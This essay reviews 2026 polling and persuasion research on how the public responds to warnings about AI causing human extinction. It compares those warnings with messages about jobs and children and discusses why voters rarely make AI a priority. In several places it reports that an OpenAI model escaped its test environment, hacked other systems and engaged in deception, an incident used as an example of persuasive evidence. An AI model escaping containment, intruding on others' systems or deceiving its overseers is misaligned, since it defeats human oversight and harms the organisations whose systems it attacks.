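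In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counter-arguments. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. The researchers removed the counter-arguments for the main poll of 500 people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20% of this group raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, with an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. So brief counter-arguments were enough to turn a small overall rise into a fall, at least among the people who saw them in the first poll.

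The polls also give a reason to distrust small changes of this kind. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, yet people rated it the third most compelling. They may have read carelessly, or a rating of "compelling" may not mean much when someone has no stake in the answer.

Expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. This may be partly because the text gave 5% as an example of the substantial weight experts put on extinction, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. A reader of the results suggested that participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number.

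Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also found limits to citing prominent people's warnings. In these tests, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July 2026, the researchers told groups of conservatives and liberals that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

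For the August groups, the researchers replaced the executives with a recent event: an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering to them. The script had also changed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the reaction. Still, it makes sense that people who doubt predictions about AI would be more persuaded by something it had already done.

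The same groups also heard an optimistic script against regulation, and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. That is encouraging for campaigners, but the script was a weak argument against regulation. A script that accepted the danger but argued that regulation would let China take the lead in AI might have been more persuasive, because some conservative men raised that worry without prompting. In the July groups, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

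### On the doorstep

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is an account by a volunteer who campaigned in 2026 for Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue get this kind of response. About 90% of voters who talked to the volunteer stayed for the whole conversation, which included warnings that people could lose control of AI.

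It is unclear whether those voters were thinking about extinction. One reader replied that, to most people, losing control of AI means that companies, employers and governments control it instead. The volunteer conceded that these conversations did not end in agreement about the probability of doom. The volunteer also judged whether a conversation had been persuasive by guessing how the voter would now vote.

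In *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, another canvasser who surveyed people at their doors in New York and New Jersey concluded that regulating AI would help candidates of either party. The canvasser warned that people who answer the door to a stranger with a survey are unusual, and that people in apartment buildings were harder to reach. These accounts are useful mainly for showing that ordinary voters don't always laugh at the subject.

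### From opinions to actions

Very few of these studies measured what people did. Readers of Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The Observatory's participants said they would be more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause. Both are intentions, and nobody checked whether people followed through. The main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no result for their petition.

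*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* suggests that learning about a harm from AI can raise support for restrictions without much effect on private behaviour. In its experiment, some parents were told that unrestricted AI tools could weaken children's quantitative skills in the long run. They came to believe it and became more supportive of collective restrictions, but their demand for the tools barely changed. A parent may not want their own child to be the only one without AI, but still welcome limits that apply to everyone. Existential risk is similar, because nobody can make themselves safer by giving up a chatbot. Frightened people who keep using AI may therefore still support regulation, though emails to legislators and votes would be better evidence of that than survey answers.

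### How long does it last?

The Observatory did not test how long its effects lasted, but suggested from earlier research that about half tends to persist. Recent experiments on other political subjects found that less of the effect lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer, usually about ten months. By then, 14% of the AI persuaders' effect remained, and researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

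In a third experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. While it was doing this, it moved people's attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with a chatbot that gave a balanced account. Nine weeks after it stopped, the difference had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

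If the Observatory's 15-point rise in support for a pause faded at the rates in the first two of these experiments, five or six points would remain after a month and about two after ten months. This is only a rough guide, because the effect of warnings about extinction might fade more slowly if they are memorable, or faster if most people have no reason to think about them again. Campaigns also repeat their messages, and news about AI may remind people of what they heard. But a bill can take a year or more to pass, so most of one video's effect would probably be gone by the time legislators voted.

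## Does it move people more than arguments about jobs, children and other present harms?

A warning about extinction can raise concern, but campaigners have limited time and money, so they also need to know whether a warning about jobs or children would do more. When researchers ask people to choose between messages, extinction usually does badly. There is much less evidence that the more popular messages lead anyone to act, and in the largest experiment a warning about job losses did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

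### Choosing between eighteen messages

The main evidence for leading with jobs and children is the message test in *From catastrophic to concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

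Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. It forces people to make trade-offs, whereas someone who rates messages one at a time can give them all top marks.

Each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people chose a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. Scores range from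 −1, if people always chose the message as least compelling, to 1, if they always chose it as most compelling. A score of 0 means they chose it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality and mental health.

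The ranking changed somewhat with age. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second to last in most other groups, so the paper's abstract is slightly overstated in describing the theme as the lowest performer "across all demographics". People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to jobs and children, perhaps because they were thinking of their families' prospects rather than their own. Inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34. A group recruiting students might therefore lose less by talking about extinction than a group recruiting pensioners.

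Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, even though almost nobody has encountered such weapons and the other two problems are part of many people's lives. That result doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their own lives. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and the researchers suspect that international tensions raised the scores. Even so, the sponsor of a bill on catastrophic risk might do better by talking about weapons than about the end of humanity.

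### What a last place means

Every question in the test produced one winner and one loser, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages made people more determined to act or none did. Participants only judged which messages were compelling. The test had no control group, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed or whether anyone later signed a petition.

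People making that judgement may favour messages they already agree with. Someone who fears losing their job will probably pick the message about jobs, but may learn nothing from it. A message about extinction could come last and still change more minds, because fewer people have thought about the subject. Roniger's experiment found that articles about existential risk raised people's estimates of the danger.

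The wording of a few messages can also matter a lot. One mental health message, in which a user says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. The researchers report that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but with only three messages per theme they could not test this thoroughly. A better set of extinction messages might have closed part of the gap.

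The researchers made the messages similar in length to keep the comparison fair, but their organisations recommend leading with present harms. The comparison would be more convincing if people who favour talking about extinction had written the extinction messages.

The test is most useful to a campaigner who has room for one sentence on a leaflet, and less useful to someone like García Martínez, who had 45 minutes with each politician and could answer questions.

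### Dangers that people can picture

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans five quotations about AI. The quotations came from well-known people, and the survey presented them without saying who wrote them.

Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must make moral judgement a fundamental part of their work (60% nationally). Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people and for a rich elite came next, with 44%. Fewer agreed with the three enthusiastic statements: 38% agreed with Sam Altman about scientific progress, 35% with the White House adviser David Sacks about cutting red tape, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation.

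These figures suggest that voters prefer caution to enthusiasm. They do not show whether arguments about extinction move voters more than arguments about jobs, because none of the five quotations included the argument that AI could end humanity. The quotations also differ greatly in what readers must accept to agree with them. An appeal to moral judgement is hard to object to, while Hawley accuses AI of undermining America itself.

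Toscano and Stone asked a more helpful question in the same survey, which was whether AI companies should face major fines or other penalties in five situations. Support for penalties was 70% if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant. It fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for incorrect help with studying.

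Voters were about as ready to punish a company for a rogue system as for the death of a child. This does not fit well with the idea that people care only about present harms. One explanation is that each scenario described a particular event and asked what should follow, so voters didn't have to judge how likely it was. A power plant shutdown is also far easier to imagine than human extinction, and far less serious.

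The institute has a stake in the debate because it has repeatedly warned against preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. It says it tried to word the survey neutrally, and some participants complained that the questions favoured the AI industry.

The survey also included an experiment in which the researchers randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Making companies liable for harm to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, though Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about what people say they would do. None of the candidates promised to prevent a catastrophe, so the experiment cannot show whether that promise would have won more votes or fewer.

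### A real incident

The Engagious dial tests suggest that describing a real incident can make a catastrophe easier to picture. In August 2026, the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment made the danger more plausible to participants than executives' warnings had in July. The model's hacking victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion.

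The researchers had expected the script to win people's trust by starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. In July, people heard about these familiar harms first and still found the larger danger implausible. This counts against the hope that someone who worries about chatbots and children will easily go on to worry about losing control of AI. They may need to see that a system has already done something similar.

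The scripts ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stricter export controls on chips. Because the July groups supported these policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, a campaign for them may not need to mention extinction. A campaign for a more drastic policy, such as a worldwide halt, might need to, but the researchers did not test such a policy. Most of the conservative men who worried that China would not restrain itself favoured a binding agreement, which hints at support for international rules.

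Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

Focus groups are good at uncovering reasons like these. In July, for example, the script included a warning that AI was making people dumber, which did poorly because people who used AI did not think it was happening to them. The researchers replaced it with a warning that AI was dehumanising, which did much better. A poll would have shown that the first warning was unpopular, but probably not why.

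Focus groups cannot show how common a view is. Engagious held its sessions on four days, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Even if a story horrifies everyone in a room, they may be only a dozen people who agreed to spend an evening talking about AI. The groups also heard about jobs, children and catastrophe in a single script, so their reactions cannot show which argument would have worked best alone.

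### Do warnings about jobs lead to action?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues looked for effects on action as well as opinion. They registered their plan in advance, then surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented speeches by a politician, or no speech. In the pessimistic speech, the politician warned that automation and AI would bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician promised better jobs, along with policies to promote the technology. The balanced speech combined the two. People had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing, so most probably read it with some care.

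The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The speeches changed those shares as follows, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
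|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The warning about jobs therefore changed opinion the way a campaigner would want, but it didn't make people more willing to sign. Only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced the potential for mobilisation, although according to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI does so in general.

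The pessimistic speech also did little to direct people towards rules for AI in particular. Support for curbs on large technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI and social media, rose slightly after every speech, even the optimistic one. Someone who reads that jobs are disappearing could reasonably ask for retraining or better unemployment benefits rather than AI regulation.

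About 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only 320 did, just under 3% of the sample. More than half of them signed the balanced petition, and roughly 115 signed the one to protect workers. One reason for the drop is that people had to leave the survey and sign publicly on Change.org, and the survey company allowed the link only at the end.

The experiment shows that saying "I would sign" is a poor guide to signing. But Battiston and colleagues could not match the real signatures to the speeches people had read, so it does not show whether the warning about jobs changed how many people signed. It also did not test a speech about extinction, which might have done even worse.

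Older people may be an exception. Among those over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, which fits older Americans' strong response to messages about jobs in the choice test. But the researchers looked at about a dozen groups, so one or two results could easily look significant by chance. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of any speech on policy views.

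People may worry about their jobs without seeing the problem as political. In focus groups for *From catastrophic to concrete*, participants cared a great deal about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign about jobs would have to persuade people both that AI is a threat and that a law could help. Attitudes may have changed since late 2024, as more people have seen AI do parts of their work.

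### Children and data centres

Warnings about children may be more likely to lead to action. Participants in the same focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Parents are also less likely to think a child should deal with a dangerous product alone.

Google searches give some support to the view that present harms move people more. *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in late August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. But a search takes a few seconds, so it is weak evidence that someone was moved, and it isn't fair to compare a death that dominates the news for a week with a statement about the future. The paper also calls search data a limited measure.

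*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, describes a more direct test of willingness to act. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, ran the British trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the index they used, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

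This is stronger evidence against leading with extinction than the American choice test, because it was a randomised trial with a plan registered in advance. But the real difference in willingness could be fairly small, because the index may simply give the top harm a score of 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it moved 14% of people, or a seventh as many as the environment did.

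By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a much larger share than in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because signing was easier or because people cared more about AI by 2026. The post does not break the figure down by harm, so it is unclear which one produced the most signatures.

Messages about jobs came first in the American test but well behind messages about the environment in Britain. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the American test had no environmental messages. Which message comes first depends on which others are tested.

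The environment's high score fits the opposition to data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 American community groups organising against them, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a project. The post contrasts this with the about 300 people who came to a February 2026 protest in London by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction.

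The contrast is a little unfair, since signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest, and ControlAI's petition about extinction has more than 200,000 signatures. But people who live near a planned data centre have a clear reason to act, a nearby official to put pressure on and a good chance of winning. They want the company not to build there, and a town council can grant that without changing how anyone trains or tests an AI system.

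## Why do many voters think AI could end humanity while few vote on it?

Residents who fight a data centre are responding to something they will see, hear and pay for. Far more people tell pollsters that AI may wipe out humanity, but hardly any of them treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

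### How the question changes the answer

Three other polls from 2026 seem to show much more belief than this, though the four polls did not all ask about the same thing. A Politico poll described in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) put the figure at 63%, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 73%. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 84% agreed with a related statement.

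| Poll | Month (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, in Hashim and colleagues | September | AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University | September | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned |
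| AI Policy Institute | June | The risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% agreed |

One person could give all four answers without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity would not call that likely, but they might well call it a moderate risk, would probably be concerned about it, and would want Congress to act. The 27% is therefore the best of these figures for how many people expect extinction, and the larger ones are closer to how many won't rule it out.

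Some of the difference may also come from a real change of opinion. Between June and mid-September, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development, so people polled later had heard much more about the danger.

Some people who fear for humanity are thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may be thinking of a war or an engineered disease. A campaigner who cites the 73% to support a ban on superintelligence is probably counting a lot of people who are afraid of something else.

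### How few people put it first

Answers about priorities also depend on how many issues people can name. The Argument let voters name two, which gives AI a better chance of being mentioned than if they could name only one. In August 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 American adults for the single most important problem facing the country. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democratic values with 13% and corruption with 11%. The published results have no separate category for AI, and 7% gave some other answer. At most 7% can therefore have named AI, unless worries about it were counted under jobs or another category.

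Hashim and colleagues cite a September ranking by the pollster David Shor in which AI came 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly level with crime. In the Ipsos poll, crime got 2%, and so did the environment and climate. Legislatures often pass laws on both, so a low ranking does not rule out a law.

The rankings also leave out issues that voters place just below the top. If every voter considered AI the third most important issue, it would score zero on a question that allows two answers. The low figures do show that very few people would currently choose a candidate because of AI, so a senator who votes against a popular AI bill has little to fear from voters.

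### Do believers care more about AI than other voters?

Voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem only slightly more likely than voters overall to rank AI as a priority, which suggests that the belief does little to change their priorities. In The Argument's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and according to Jain, 25% of voters thought so but did not rank AI as an important issue. If that means they left AI out of their top two issues, the remaining 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI high. That is roughly 7% of believers (2 ÷ 27), compared with 6% of all voters.

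The 6% of voters who ranked AI high includes both believers and non-believers, so it is fairer to compare the two groups. Believers accounted for 2 of those 6 percentage points, and the other 4 came from the 73% of voters who did not call extinction likely. About 5.5% of non-believers (4 ÷ 73) therefore ranked AI high. The rate among believers was slightly higher, by about two percentage points.

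The published percentages are rounded, so 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and 25% could be off by as much. The 2-point gap between them could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, which puts the share of believers who ranked AI high between about 4% and 11%. Believers might be half as likely as other voters to treat AI as a priority, or three times as likely. But even at 11%, about eight in nine believers put two other issues first.

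This is discouraging for a campaign that hopes to make AI a voting issue by convincing more people that extinction is likely. Suppose it raised belief from 27% to 40%, which would be a very large shift, and the new believers prioritised AI as often as existing ones do. The share of voters with AI in their top two issues would rise by 13 × (7.4% − 5.5%), or about a quarter of a percentage point. With the most favourable rounding, it would rise by about one point.

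About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI high did not think extinction likely. They may have worried about jobs, data centres, or a chance of catastrophe they considered small but unacceptable.

### Avoiding the thought of death

*From catastrophic to concrete*, which reported the choice test in which extinction came last, offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction do not move people to act. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and playing down or rejecting the message. Researchers have reported such effects in several settings, including advertising, and people are often reluctant to talk about death even with those they trust. *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches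 people's attention and then triggers these defences.

The paper acknowledges having no experiments that show this happening with AI, and the available evidence suggests the opposite. People who reject a message would be expected to deny the danger, yet most Americans say in polls that the danger is real. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised estimates of the risk more than the hopeful one did.

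A weaker version of the theory, in which people accept that AI could kill them but quickly think about something else, would fit the polls better. But voters don't seem to avoid other subjects that involve death. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists healthcare and the war with Iran among voters' top three priorities in October 2026, along with the economy.

### Misjudging exponential growth

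People also tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, even if they are educated and know about this mistake. For example, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. If an agent can do a one-hour task today and a two-hour task in seven months, someone who expects another hour every seven months will predict six-hour tasks after 35 months, but five doublings give 32-hour tasks. The paper suggests that people therefore dismiss scenarios of very fast AI progress as unrealistic.

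Polling on AI shows some sign of this. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll with the same title as the September one, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said slower. This is consistent with the public having underestimated the pace, though people could also have been surprised because they had not followed the subject.

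This bias explains a lack of urgency better than a lack of belief. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 2090 can reasonably put this year's rent first. To test this explanation, a pollster would have to ask people when they expect a catastrophe and check whether those who expect it soon rank AI higher as an issue. If they don't, teaching people about exponential growth will not make them vote on AI.

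### Nothing to compare it with

The third explanation is that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. It rests on the self-reference effect, the tendency of people to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The effect is well established for memory, but the paper also applies it to what people engage with and act on, which is a bigger claim.

This explanation has better evidence about AI than the other two. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, and only 10% were very concerned. People can expect a disaster for the country without picturing themselves in it. By contrast, people in the same poll opposed having a data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason.

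The Argument's poll offers tentative support for this. Voters generally opposed banning automation, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger "stays theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

Human extinction is personally relevant to everyone who answered the survey, but people probably can't picture how it would happen to them. Campaigners can help by describing real incidents, for instance.

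Voters' views on unemployment count against all of these explanations except perhaps the last. Hashim and colleagues report that 80% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI will cause mass unemployment. Most adults can easily imagine losing a job without having to think about death. But the expectation of mass unemployment hasn't made AI a top issue either, so the reason AI ranks low isn't specific to extinction.

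### What people search for

The paper also uses worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but hardly changed during the first international AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped three times, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots: in April 2023 (a Belgian man), October 2024 (Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). Only the August 2025 jump came with a clear rise in searches for "AI regulation".

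The paper treats that rise as evidence that concrete harms create demand for rules. But the first two deaths linked to chatbots didn't raise searches for regulation, so such a death isn't enough by itself. Raine's age can't explain the difference, because Setzer was a teenager too. Perhaps the difference is that many more people were using chatbots by 2025, but one case isn't enough to tell.

The searches also fit poorly with the theory about death, because a teenager's suicide is a painful reminder of mortality and many people looked it up.

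Google's charts can also mislead because they show relative interest rather than the number of searches. Google scales each chart to the highest point of any term on it, so a spike in one term flattens the others. Many people could still have searched for a term whose line is near zero next to "AI suicide" in August 2025. And someone frightened by the 2023 statement might well have searched for "will AI kill us" or "Geoffrey Hinton" instead of "AI extinction".

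### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear war is a counterexample to this, because it also threatened humanity but did lead people to protest. The paper lists *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, among films that made an issue more salient. A footnote raises the question of why an abstract threat of mass death worked in that case.

Its answer is that nuclear war felt real to people in 1983. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school, and millions of people in Europe and Asia had lived through the firebombing of their cities. People with such memories had also built the treaties and the international agency that restrain nuclear weapons. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover.

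This is a reasonable defence of the idea that people need something to compare a danger with, but it undermines most of the argument about death. If a film that showed Americans dying of radiation sickness could mobilise its viewers, thoughts of death don't reliably make people disengage.

The defence is weaker for the film's own audience. No enemy had bombed American cities on the mainland, and more than half of Americans alive in 1983 were born after the war. They knew about Hiroshima only from photographs, lessons and films. So people can picture a catastrophe they haven't experienced, and AI campaigners might be able to help them do so, though a photograph of a destroyed city is more persuasive than a scenario.

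The anti-nuclear movement had another advantage that isn't in the footnote. Anyone could understand its demand that both superpowers stop building more nuclear weapons. The public was already mobilised when the film came out, and an enormous crowd had rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982, over a year earlier.

### Answers that cost nothing

Other explanations do not depend on anything special about extinction. The simplest is that many people who tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity do not believe it in the way they believe their rent will go up. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain to happen". Most of them presumably do not live as if they believed that. Some may have been expressing a general dislike of AI or of the companies that make it.

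The AI Policy Institute's poll shows how easily answers about AI shift. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. But when respondents had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. The two proposals differ, but they are close enough that more people should have chosen the ban if their opinions were firm. Similarly, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards.

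People do accept some tradeoffs in these polls, although they also give up nothing by saying so in a survey. According to Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters wanted to slow AI down for safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us".

The Argument's figures can be read differently if many stated beliefs are shallow. If only one in five of the 27% meant what they said, sincere believers would be about 5% of voters. If all of the 2% who ranked AI high were among them, over a third of sincere believers would be treating it as a priority. Real belief would then matter a great deal, but few voters would hold it. Campaigners would need to convince fewer people more deeply, perhaps with something like García Martínez's 45-minute meetings, instead of slightly shifting how millions answer surveys.

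### Other problems, and nobody to vote for

AI also competed with other pressing issues for voters' attention in 2026. The United States was at war, and Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) found support for those priorities among voters from both major parties. Someone who believes AI could end humanity in the future may still want Congress to deal with a present war first.

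The events of 2026 can't be the whole reason. In June 2025, before the war with Iran that began in 2026, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People already ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Some of these problems overlap with AI, so someone who fears losing their job to AI might name unemployment instead.

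Even voters who put AI first would have struggled to vote on it, because the parties had not taken clear sides. In PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, the journalist Clara Ence Morse says that you can't predict politicians' positions on AI from their party, as you can with abortion or immigration. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September voters trusted Republicans only slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, which left those voters no obvious way to reward or punish anyone.

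The remedy people wanted was vague. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. Because slowing AI is not a specific policy, a voter can't easily tell which candidate would deliver it.

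The lack of a remedy is a better explanation for why people don't vote on AI than for why they don't call it important. In the Ipsos poll, 11% named corruption as the country's main problem, though few of them can have expected either party to end it. AI's low ranking probably has more to do with competition from other problems and shallow belief in the risk.

### Has either number been rising?

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown since 2023, but apparently only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%. Combining the two groups would show a rise and hide the lack of change among conservatives.

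Polls differ on how partisan the issue has become. The AI Policy Institute calls party differences "negligible", since 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Almost anyone can agree that Congress should address a serious risk, so the first question doesn't show differences in how strongly people feel, which are a better guide to who might vote on AI.

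The polls also differ on timing. YouGov described concern as rising quickly that September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, but was 53% in late September, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents. Both findings could be right, because news of an escaped model might make people more worried about AI in general without changing what they expect from the chatbot on their phone.

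There is less evidence that AI has become a higher priority for voters. *From catastrophic to concrete* cites surveys going back to 2019 in which AI ranked low. In June 2026, 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but people can expect AI to matter more to other voters without intending to change their own priorities.

Jain expects any change to be sudden, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. That ruling changed the law for millions of women at once. The escape of OpenAI's model was also a real event, but most voters will have felt no effect from it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs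 still ranked well above AI among voters' concerns just before the November election.

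## Does attention to existential risk crowd out present harms?

Voters, editors, donors and legislators have little attention to spare for AI. Some people who study AI's present harms think warnings about extinction draw attention away from those harms. If so, the existential-risk argument could hinder regulation even while it persuades people, because a legislature might spend a year debating superintelligence and never address biased hiring software.

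### The case that it distracts

The best-known version of this distraction argument is by Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists harms that AI tools already cause, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Hanna and Bender think AI companies' warnings steer regulators away from these harms. In summer 2023, for example, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call the commitments toothless, and think the wording hinted at an apocalypse instead of harms people were already suffering.

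Bender was still making the argument in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that AI companies were trying to distract people from environmental destruction and exploited workers.

Hanna and Bender also think the danger is imaginary. They compare chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a stock answer to any question, and say that chatbots cannot reason. That part of their case has become less convincing, and loss of control has been harder to dismiss since an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in 2026. But a real danger can also distract people from present harms. A hospital that spent its whole budget preparing for a pandemic would neglect its cancer patients.

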